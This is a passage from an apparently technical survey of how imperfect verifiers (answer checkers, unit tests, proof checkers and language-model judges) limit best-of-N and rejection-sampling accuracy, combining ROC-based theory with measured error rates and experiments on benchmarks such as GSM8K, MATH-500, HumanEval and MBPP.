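For the square-root verifier, the accuracy of rejection sampling simplifies to 1/(1 + 4√FPR), which approaches 100% as the FPR approaches zero. Reaching 90% requires an FPR of about 0.08% and 162 draws on average. The two-line verifier's curve has a slope of 3 at the origin, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.6/1.4, or 43%. It reaches this limit at an average of 4.3 draws, and stricter thresholds require more draws without improving accuracy.

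| Average draws | Rejection sampling, square-root | Rejection sampling, two-line | Best-of-N, square-root | Best-of-N, two-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 27.0% | 27.0% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 35.8% | 40.9% | 32.5% | 32.6% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 42.9% | 44.4% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 85.4% | 42.9% | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 42.9% | 100% | 42.9% |

The two-line verifier is the better choice for rejection sampling with four draws, but with 100 draws its accuracy is half that of the square-root verifier. AUC cannot show this reversal because it averages over the whole curve, while selection from many samples depends on a small region near the left edge, where the FPR is low. Some training losses therefore concentrate on that region.

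*Whether or Where?* (2026) makes the same point about average ranking measures. If two verifiers differ only on a small fraction of the highest scores, their average measures differ by an amount of the same order as that fraction, yet one verifier's performance can keep improving as N grows while the other's declines. The range of scores that matters also moves higher as N grows. A decline that begins at about three draws reflects errors around the 75th percentile of scores, whereas one that begins at 68 draws reflects errors around the 98.6th percentile.

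On a benchmark of real reward models, *Whether or Where?* found that average ranking accuracy predicted almost perfectly which cases would decline, and that a measure focused on the top scores was not clearly better. The models whose top scores were unreliable also ranked outputs poorly overall. An average measure can therefore help screen out poor verifiers, but it cannot guarantee that a verifier's highest scores are reliable.

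An average measure can be even more misleading when it pools outputs from different questions. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) gives the extreme case of a score that depends only on the question. Such a score can rank outputs well across a dataset, but it is no better than chance at choosing between candidates for the same question.

### Why results with few samples cannot predict results with many

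In the table, the two verifiers' best-of-N accuracies are within 0.2 percentage points of each other up to four draws, but their limits as N grows are 57 points apart. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, accuracy with few draws does not determine accuracy with many. Knowing the exact accuracy of rejection sampling at every average number of draws up to some maximum reveals the ROC curve only down to a certain FPR. Below that point, the curve could drop to a TPR of zero, so that the highest-scoring outputs are all wrong and accuracy falls to zero. It could also keep the same TPR all the way to an FPR of zero, so that stricter thresholds remove only wrong outputs and accuracy rises to 100%.

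Assuming a concave ROC curve rules out a fall in accuracy, but accuracy that is still rising at the largest budget for which it is known may level off there or go on to reach 100%. A similar result holds for best-of-N. For any verifier whose limiting accuracy is below 100%, and any number of draws n, there are other verifiers that match its accuracy as closely as desired up to n draws, but whose accuracy then tends to zero or to 100%.

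To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues used models from the Qwen3 and Llama families as both generators and verifiers. The verifier reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 0 to 10, usually averaged over five attempts. For a few individual questions, they sampled 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve and used it to predict accuracy. The predictions were very close to the results of simulated selection. However, the same 1,000 answers supplied both the curve and the simulation, so this is stronger evidence that the formulas are correct than that they can forecast accuracy. On one GSM8K question, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for different verifiers up to N = 3 and then diverged.

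They also ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. They stopped rejection sampling after 25 draws and counted a question with no accepted answer as a failure. Rejection sampling was more accurate for the same average number of draws, but best-of-N caught up as that number grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well with few draws, but their performance diverged with more. The theorems cover only single questions, but these results are evidence that the same patterns appear in averages over many questions.

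Forecasts over a short range can still work. Iyengar used two to six attempts per software issue to predict best-of-N accuracy for up to 16 attempts. A simple power-law curve was off by 1.6 percentage points on average, and a forecast built from the score distributions was off by 3.3. The distribution-based forecast was very sensitive to the highest scores. Replacing their observed distribution with a bell curve turned a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate.

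### Bounds from squared error and optimal transport

The ROC results are exact, but they require each output to be either right or wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, allow graded rewards, such as how helpful an answer is. They measure the verifier by its mean squared error, ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over the generator's outputs. For a task where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of perfect accuracy is, up to constant factors and once N is at least 1/p,

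e^(−Np) + √(N × ε²).

The first term covers the chance that none of the draws is correct, and the second comes from the verifier's errors. Best-of-N makes any output at most N times as likely as in a single draw, so it raises the verifier's mean squared error on the chosen output by at most a factor of N. If ε² is 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for one draw and 0.5 for 25. At 100 draws it is 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

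Huang and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because for some verifiers the loss from best-of-N grows roughly as √(N × ε²). For a verifier with a concave ROC curve, the bound is far too pessimistic, since drawing more outputs never hurts. Mean squared error does not distinguish these cases because it does not measure whether the errors are among the top scores. It also depends on the scale of the scores, so halving every score changes the error but not which output is selected.

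Their remedy, an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, estimates a cutoff from a batch of outputs and accepts new ones with a probability proportional to how far they score above it. This limits how strongly it can favour any single output, so its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. In their GSM8K experiments, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while the new algorithm's accuracy did not fall. The guarantee depends on setting the strength of the limit well, but the ideal strength depends on quantities that are usually unknown.

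Another possible measure is pairwise error, which concerns how the verifier ranks two outputs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that if rewards have no upper limit, the loss can be arbitrarily large even as this error tends to zero. A reward for correctness is at most 1, which limits the loss.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, treat selection as moving probability from the generator's outputs to a better set of outputs. The transport cost is the smallest share of outputs that has to be replaced. They assume an accept-or-reject verifier with a known acceptance rate, and they limit how far the selected outputs may depart from the generator's usual distribution. For their sampling methods, the loss compared with the best selection allowed by that limit is

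transport cost × (1 − α × J), where J = TPR − FPR.

The factor α depends on the base rate, the acceptance rate and the limit. While the limit is tight, loosening it increases the loss, because ideal selection improves faster than selection by an imperfect verifier. In a middle range, a good enough verifier can reduce the loss, and beyond that range the loss stays constant. In experiments with Qwen3 models, the loss followed this three-part curve.

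When the limit is loose, the transport cost is 1 − p and α is the base rate divided by the acceptance rate. In the running example, the loss is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8/0.26), or 31%, which is the gap between the 69% ceiling and 100%. J alone is not enough to predict the loss, because a verifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of zero also has a J of 0.8 but has zero loss.

### Selecting step by step

A process reward model can select while an answer is still being written, which can greatly reduce the work needed. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a generator writes zeros and ones at random, and only a string of D zeros is correct. On average, finding the correct string takes 2ᴰ × D calls to the generator if only complete strings are checked, but 2D calls if a perfect verifier checks each symbol. For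 20 symbols, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

When an imperfect verifier checks each step of a chain, the chance that the answer contains an error grows with the number of steps. Suppose 90% of proposed steps are correct, the verifier accepts every correct step and 10% of wrong ones, and any accepted wrong step makes the answer wrong. Each accepted step then has a 98.9% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, a 50-step answer is correct 58% of the time and a 200-step answer only 11% of the time.

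Small scoring errors can also add up even when no single step is wrong. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, consider strings of the letters a, b and c, where any string without a c is correct. Ideally, selection would return all correct strings equally often. Suppose the verifier always rejects c but overrates partial strings ending in a by 10%. Step-by-step selection then picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 steps, this adds about two extra a's, which is hard to notice. Over 10,000 steps, it adds about 238, or nearly five standard deviations, so the selected strings hardly overlap with the intended mix.

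In another example, the verifier's scores are accurate but arrive one step late. They don't help choose the current step, so the selected outputs are no better than unfiltered ones. But they do show whether the previous step was a mistake, which suggests letting the system go back.

Botta and colleagues tested a simple form of backtracking. When the verifier rejects a partial output, the system erases the last few tokens (the units of text a model generates) and replaces them with the generator's most likely choices. In generating test cases for Python functions, this method produced more accurate and more diverse outputs than standard baselines, with less computation.

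Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a method with a mathematical guarantee. At each point, it randomly either adds a step to the partial output or removes the last one. The chance of adding a particular step is proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the extended output. The chance of removing the last step is proportional to the verifier's score for the current partial output. In the long run, the relative frequency of each complete output depends only on its probability under the generator and its final score, so errors in the intermediate scores cancel out.

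If every intermediate score is within a constant factor of its true value and the final scores are exact, VGB gets as close as desired to the intended distribution. The number of moves needed to produce a complete output grows roughly with the cube of its length, though the paper says a small change can reduce this to the square. Under a weaker assumption about average errors, VGB guarantees only that typical good outputs do not become too rare.

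The experiments used short outputs and a version of VGB that the theory does not cover, because it stopped at the first complete output. On strings of balanced brackets, no baseline that used a similar number of generator calls was better on both accuracy and diversity. On Python test cases, VGB came closer to the intended distribution of lengths than step-by-step selection without backtracking, but the two were about equal on the mix of data types. These gains usually required extra computation. Backtracking also cannot correct a verifier that accepts wrong complete outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues note that VGB cannot converge to the intended distribution without exact final scores, although it still keeps errors from building up along the chain.

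## How often real verifiers are wrong

The formulas so far take a verifier's two error rates as given. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that whether a verifier errs more by accepting wrong outputs or by rejecting correct ones depends mostly on what it checks and who built it. A checker that looks for one reference answer tends to reject correct outputs written in another form. A test suite that tries only a few inputs tends to accept wrong programs, and language-model judges also tend to accept wrong outputs.

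Most of these rates come from comparing one verifier with a better one, such as a longer test suite, a stronger model or a human reader. Mistakes in the better verifier then look like mistakes in the one being tested, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which verifier it was measured against.

### Answer checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets, generated answers with several models, and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the reference. GPT-4o's decisions agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples. When the answers came from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of those the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers' FNR averaged 14% and reached 22% on a harder dataset. On general science questions,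 one of them rejected 53% of correct answers.

The FPR implied by a precision above 99% depends on the share of answers that are correct. With an FNR of 14%, the FPR is below 0.9% if half the answers are correct, but it could be as high as 3.5% if 80% are.

Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a direct measurement from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). On MATH-500, a rule-based checker had an FNR of 10.4% and made no false positives. Gupta and Joshi do not say how the answers' true correctness was determined. The checker's true FPR could also be above zero. If the test included 150 wrong answers, a checker with a true FPR of 2% would still have a 5% chance of accepting none of them.

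*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, 38.5%, but this is the share of rejected responses that were correct. The researchers generated four responses to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems and collected 226,000 that a rule-based checker had rejected even though they were in the required format. Two language models then reviewed the rejections, and a response counted as correct only if both judged it correct. When the researchers read 200 of the responses counted as correct, they disagreed with the models on only one. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

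The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not an FNR, but the study's numbers allow a rough estimate of the FNR. There were about a million responses, so the checker accepted at most 774,000. If all of those were correct, the 87,000 mistaken rejections would make the FNR about 10%, and it would be higher if fewer were correct.

Small choices of configuration can matter as much as the choice of checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by E. Xin that rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, so every rejection was an error. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of the rewrites. These figures are not FNRs for real outputs, because generators may rarely write answers in some of the forms tested. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepts any answer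 that is off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more.

The reference answer can be wrong too, and the checker then makes both kinds of error on the same problem, rejecting the right answer and accepting the wrong one that matches the reference. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large dataset of judgments on individual reasoning steps.

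A model that rechecks the answers rejected by a rule-based verifier can recover some false negatives. When Huang and colleagues added a small language model to do this, the combined system accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers, and its precision stayed above 98%. Rechecking only the rejected answers cannot lower the FPR, because the system still accepts everything the rules accept.

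### Unit tests

Researchers usually measure a test suite's errors by running a longer suite on the same programs. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold reduced models' measured success rates by up to 28.9%, so the original tests had accepted many wrong programs. This drop is not a false-positive rate, because it also depends on how many wrong programs the models wrote.

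In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. According to the survey, MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these accepted programs were wrong. The extended tests had rejected the others by mistake, so the true false-acceptance rate was roughly half the measured one.

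Zhang also points out that a test suite that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time. These errors are concentrated in a few tasks, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

Tests for larger software projects have similar gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by S. Rajan that searched for incorrect patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt found one on 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts found one on 28.5%. These percentages count tasks with at least one known gap. They don't measure how often an ordinary wrong patch would pass, and that rate could be much lower because the audit deliberately searched for gaps.

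Writing more tests can replace false positives with false negatives. When a language model wrote new tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the official correct patch. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' earlier finding that model-written verification programs often reject every solution.

### Proof checkers

Unless it has a bug, a proof checker such as Lean has an FPR of effectively zero for the formal statement, but it does not check that the statement matches the original problem. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring a number to be both even and odd, any conclusion can be proved from them, so the proof is no evidence that the intended problem has been solved. A formula can also look the same as the original but mean something different. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers.

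Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some benchmark statements were trivially true, which inflates a generator's score, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers it. A separate system that translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them had a precision of 84.5%. That is far below what a proof checker achieves on the formal statement alone, though the survey does not break the figure down by cause.

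Proof checkers also produce false negatives when used to judge ordinary mathematical arguments. They reject a correct argument if nobody has formalised a step it relies on, and Stroebl and colleagues count timeouts as false negatives too.

### Models as verifiers

Language-model judges usually accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones, the reverse of answer checkers. In the study by Cai and colleagues, a language-model verifier on MATH-500 had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%, both worse than the rule-based checker's. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500 answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, taking the correctness labels released with the data as the truth. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Some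 judges also accept responses with no content.

Reward models can lean towards accepting wrong answers or towards rejecting correct ones. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured three of them in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, using a threshold to turn their scores into accept-or-reject verdicts. To get answers known to be right or wrong, they took correct answers from a dataset and spoiled half, by changing numbers in mathematics solutions or adding bugs to programs. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of the spoiled answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Another reward model made both errors often on the same mathematics data, and a third, tested on code, accepted more than half of the spoiled programs.

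The table gives the ratio TPR/FPR for each of these verifiers, and the precision each would have if half of the generator's outputs were correct.

| Verifier | Task | FPR | FNR | TPR/FPR | Precision at a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model verifier (Cai and colleagues) | Mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Eight judges, average (Iyengar) | Mathematics | 50.7% | 6.9% | 1.8 | 65% |
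| AceMath-7B-RM (El Mansouri and colleagues) | Mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 30 | 97% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (El Mansouri and colleagues) | Mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 3.1 | 76% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (El Mansouri and colleagues) | Code | 53% | 23.3% | 1.4 | 59% |

Only AceMath-7B-RM exceeds the ratio of 19 that 95% precision requires at this base rate, even though it has the highest FNR in the table. It would be the best of the five for a system that can draw many outputs, if its rates held for real outputs. They may not, because a generator's own mistakes often look plausible, while one altered number in a correct solution may be easy to spot. Its FPR of 2.0% is also an imprecise estimate, because it is based on only 15 accepted answers out of 747 spoiled ones.

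Judges that grade against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, also tend to accept too much. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge had an FPR of 10.3% and an FNR of 6.8% on medical criteria, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones. These rates were measured against the verdicts of a panel of leading models, so they exclude any mistakes that the panel and the judge share.

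### Right answers from flawed reasoning

All the rates for mathematics above treat an output as correct if its final answer is right. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 solutions, of which 300 reach the right answer, but 60 of those 300 do so by flawed reasoning. An answer checker accepts exactly the 300. There are three ways to describe its errors:

- If a correct output is one with the right answer, the checker makes no errors and its FPR is zero.
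- If a correct output also needs valid reasoning, there are 760 wrong outputs. The checker accepts 60 of them, so its FPR is 7.9%.
- If the "false-positive rate" is the share of accepted solutions with flawed reasoning, as Wang and colleagues define it, the rate is 60 out of 300, or 20%.

The right definition depends on how the solution will be used. Someone who needs only a number may not care how the model found it, but a student learning the method does. The reasoning also matters if developers train models on the accepted solutions.

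Wang and colleagues found such solutions across different models, datasets and ways of generating answers, and drawing more samples did not solve the problem. They also found that pass@N is especially vulnerable to them, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of N attempts reaches the right answer. In an extreme case, a model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options is right 25% of the time, but its pass@10 is 94%. Coverage based on final answers can therefore greatly overstate how many problems a generator can solve by valid reasoning. Catching flawed reasoning requires a verifier that checks the steps, and such verifiers also make errors.

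### How the rates change with the generator and the problem

A verifier's error rates can change greatly when the generator changes. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, using the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests of HumanEval+ as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Ranking the models by the tests' FPR on their programs gave almost the same order as ranking them by success rate. The same pattern appeared on MBPP and on programming-contest problems. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs often fail on any input, while a strong model's fail only in unusual cases that a short test suite leaves out.

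Even so, a larger share of the weak models' accepted programs is wrong, as Stroebl and colleagues found, because weak models write so many more wrong programs to begin with. The table applies the two measured rates to 1,000 programs from each model, with illustrative numbers of correct programs, all of which pass the tests:

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 850 |
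| Wrong programs | 900 | 150 |
| FPR | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs accepted | about 14 | about 47 |
| Wrong share of accepted programs | 12% | 5% |

The strong generator's FPR is about 20 times higher, but it writes about 50 times fewer wrong programs per correct one.

For reward models, setting a separate threshold for each generator can remove the effect of generator strength on the false-positive rate. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did so, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had received higher scores whether they were right or wrong, and its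 stricter threshold cancelled this out. This method requires labelled correct answers from each generator, and it can't be used with unit tests.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that language-model judges also accept a larger share of wrong answers when the generator is stronger. They used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning problems, without showing the verifiers the reference answers. To determine which answers were correct, they compared final answers with the references, using a rule-based checker and a language model to catch equivalent forms in mathematics. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi quote from the study, the FPR rose from 32% to 83% as generators became stronger.

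Problem difficulty mostly affected the false-negative rate. Verifiers rejected only 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems but 49% on the hardest quarter. The FPR showed no clear trend with difficulty. One explanation Zhou and colleagues examine is that a verifier often tries to solve the problem itself, makes a mistake, and then rejects a correct answer that disagrees with its own. Verifiers that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers, but the relationship was clearest on problems of medium difficulty.

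Rule-based checkers also do worse with stronger generators, but the errors that increase are false negatives. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because only the stronger models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. The error rate of any of these verifiers therefore depends on the generator and problems used to measure it, and needs to be measured again when the generator changes.

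### Models that check their own answers about medical images

A verifier is especially likely to share a generator's weaknesses when both are the same model. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verification Mirage* using questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows an abnormality. Six open-weight vision-language models answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh session, without seeing the reference answers.

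On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong. The FPR was higher than the FNR in 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations. The models were small, and medical images were unusually hard for them. In a comparison of five of the models, the FPR was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the models were simply lenient by having each one judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for each verifier's leniency and how convincing each generator's errors were, they found that every model was more likely to accept its own mistakes, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of comparable wrong answers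 of its own.

Two apparent remedies did little to help. When the proposed answer was hidden and the model was asked to solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. The researchers also replaced the image with a similar one to see whether the verdicts depended on the right image. The model still accepted 66.4% of the answers it had wrongly accepted before and 70.4% of those it had rightly accepted, so a verdict's dependence on the image was a poor guide to whether it was right.

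A narrower check worked better. When the model's second attempt disagreed with its original answer, the check turned the disagreement into a specific question about the image. The model answered that question without seeing either proposed answer, and its reply decided the verdict. The check overturned 23.9% of the mistaken acceptances but also 12.1% of the correct ones, so it raised the ratio TPR/FPR by about 16%, a modest gain for a verifier that accepts most wrong answers. A fuller version, MirageCheck, reduced the FPR by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hides the proposed answer.

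Repeating the self-check did not make up for its errors. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds of revision, they corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that were wrong at the start, depending on the dataset. Between 66.9% and 96.0% of those initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval.

### How quickly error detection has improved

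Many of the models behind these rates date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can be much better at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tracked this progress in *Verifying the Verifiers* with CRED, a benchmark for detecting errors in economics papers that evaluate government policies. They needed automated verifiers because they had used AI to write 1,000 such papers, too many for people to check. CRED uses a fixed classification of research errors and measures recall, the share of known errors that a verifier finds.

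In early 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%. The price of the cheapest verifier with 50% recall also fell about 90-fold in a year.

A verifier that misses an error passes flawed work, which counts here as a false positive. The rise in recall therefore means that the share of errors the best verifier missed fell from about 70% to 1%. But recall does not count false alarms, so a verifier that reported every possible error in every paper would have perfect recall and be useless.

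That is why the benchmark's precision, the share of reported errors that are real, needs a separate test. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the errors reported by an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they selected it. The test therefore doesn't measure how many false alarms Codex 5.6 Sol raises in reaching its 99% recall.

The 99% also applies only to papers with a single known error. Verifiers found a smaller share of errors when a paper contained more than one, as real papers may well do. Their confidence scores were too unreliable to use for deciding which papers could skip human review.

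## What imperfect verifiers select in experiments

### Resampling programs until they pass the tests

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether a weak model can match a strong one if it keeps writing programs until one passes the tests. They posted the study in 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier, then used the extended tests to check which accepted programs were correct. The models included GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 family, Cohere's Command models, Phi-3, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and older code models such as Code Llama and CodeGen. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP in most cases.

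The researchers used these samples to estimate each model's accuracy with unlimited draws, which is the share of its accepted programs that are correct. This limit was lower for weaker models on both benchmarks, and for some of them it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. As the ceiling formula predicts, those models cannot match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many programs they write. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct, and weaker models had a larger disadvantage on these tasks.

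The extended tests can be wrong too. Stroebl and colleagues note that counting any mistakes these tests miss would only widen the gap between models. However, correcting wrongful rejections could narrow it. The researchers dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which the extended tests rejected every program the original tests had accepted from any model, but tasks with occasional wrongful rejections would remain. Zhang later inspected MBPP and found that about half of the programs on which the two test suites disagreed were correct, so the MBPP results may overstate the gap.

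Later work supports the ceiling itself. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for contest problems and used between 8 and 64 per problem to forecast success with up to 8,192 attempts. A forecast that included the ceiling was off by 2.1 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for a power-law curve. On HumanEval the errors were 1.7 and 2.1 points, respectively. Both advantages are small, and only the contest problems provide new data, because the HumanEval samples came from the original study.

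Stroebl and colleagues also measured how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. They put each task's 200 programs in 1,000 random orders and returned the first program in each order that passed. They varied the harm from a wrong program between 0 and 8 times the benefit of a correct one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The best limit was often below ten even though computing power was treated as free, because the tasks left after several rejections were mostly hard.

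This result depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models, it rose slowly, which made many more attempts worthwhile when wrong programs did little harm. The researchers could not explain the difference.

Wrong programs that passed the original tests were also harder to read. When the prompt asked for a particular naming style, short lines or comments, they followed the instruction less often than correct programs did.

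### Adding errors to a perfect verifier

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, added errors to an accurate verifier at a chosen rate, rather than relying on the errors a test suite happens to have. A small model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. An answer checker marked them right or wrong, and Hou then reversed a random share of its verdicts. One version of the verifier checked only whether the response had the required format.

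The last column below shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 0% is the accuracy of a single answer and 100% is the accuracy of perfect selection.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, perfect verifier | 77.2% | 100% |
| Best of 32, 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% | 44% |
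| Best of 32, 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 14% |
| Best of 32, format check only | 21.3% | 1% |
| Best of 32, 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% | 0% |
| Single answer | 20.9% | 0% |

Hou attributes the steep fall to close competition among the highest-scoring answers. Since this verifier gives only two scores, the precision formula offers a simpler explanation. On average, a set of 32 answers contains about 6.7 correct and 25.3 wrong ones. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the verifier accepts about 6.0 correct and 2.5 wrong answers. With 30% reversed, it accepts about 4.7 correct and 7.6 wrong ones, so most accepted answers are wrong.

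If every question were equally hard, the formula would give ceilings of 70% and 38% for these two verifiers. The measured accuracies are lower because questions differ in difficulty, and 23% of questions had no correct answer among their 32 answers. A majority vote beat the verifier with 30% of its verdicts reversed because the vote took into account how often each answer occurred, which the verifier did not use.

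The same errors did far less harm when the verifier supplied rewards for training. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from the exact verifier. Random reversals shrink the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, but correct answers still earn more on average. Training averages over many answers, whereas selection relies on a few verdicts about one question. The comparison used one small model, with only two runs on the noisy reward and one on the exact reward. The errors were also artificial and unrelated to the content of the answers, whereas real verifiers tend to make the same mistake on similar answers.

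Reversing verdicts raises both error rates together. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) varied the two rates separately in simulations based on recorded answers by Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, Reset-and-Discard, tries each remaining problem once per round and removes those with an accepted answer before the next round. The table gives the share of HumanEval problems for which the accepted answer was correct. The budget is the average number of attempts per problem.

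| FPR | FNR | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 63.7% | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| 2% | 2% | 62.3% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| 2% | 10% | 57.3% | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| 8% | 8% | 58.9% | 81.1% | 81.5% |
| 8% | 15% | 54.3% | 80.5% | 81.0% |

Raising the FNR from 2% to 10% lowers performance by five percentage points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.3 points with five attempts. The verifier with an FPR and FNR of 8% does better than the one with an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 10% when each problem gets one attempt, but five points worse at the largest number of attempts. This matches the theory for independent errors, which predicts that false negatives matter most with few attempts and false positives with many.

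The order of attempts can hide this pattern. Meir and colleagues also simulated a system that works on one problem until the verifier accepts an answer, then moves to the next. At a budget of five, it solved 39.8% of the problems with a perfect verifier and 83.9% with a verifier whose FPR and FNR were both 5%. With the perfect verifier, the system got stuck on problems that the model could hardly ever solve, while false acceptances let it move on. Reset-and-Discard avoids getting stuck without relying on verifier errors. Meir and colleagues prove that, in a large pool of problems, it yields the most correct acceptances per attempt whenever the FPR and FNR add up to less than 100%.

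### Nine judge calls instead of one

Iyengar tested whether repeated checking by real language-model judges improves selection. The experiment used 100 answers per question from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with verdicts from eight of these judges. Each simulated call used a randomly chosen judge, and an answer passed if most calls favoured it. The system then returned one of the passing answers at random.

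| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate of wrong answers | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance rate of correct answers | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | unchanged, at about 72% | up from 57% to 64% |
| Change in success with 4 answers | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Change in success with 16 answers | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +3.3 points |
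| Change in success with 64 answers | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, most of the judges accepted many of the wrong answers, so a majority vote made those answers more likely to be accepted. Using nine judge calls lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the questions. On GPQA, the judges more often disagreed about wrong answers, and nine calls raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions. Both results fit Iyengar's condition for when extra checks lower precision. The MATH-500 result contradicts the idea that more judges always help, which assumes independent verdicts.

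These gains don't account for the budget used by the extra calls. When Iyengar counted a judge call the same as generating an answer, always using nine calls on GPQA fell 3.8 percentage points short of the best choice at each budget, and always using one call fell 2.6 points short.

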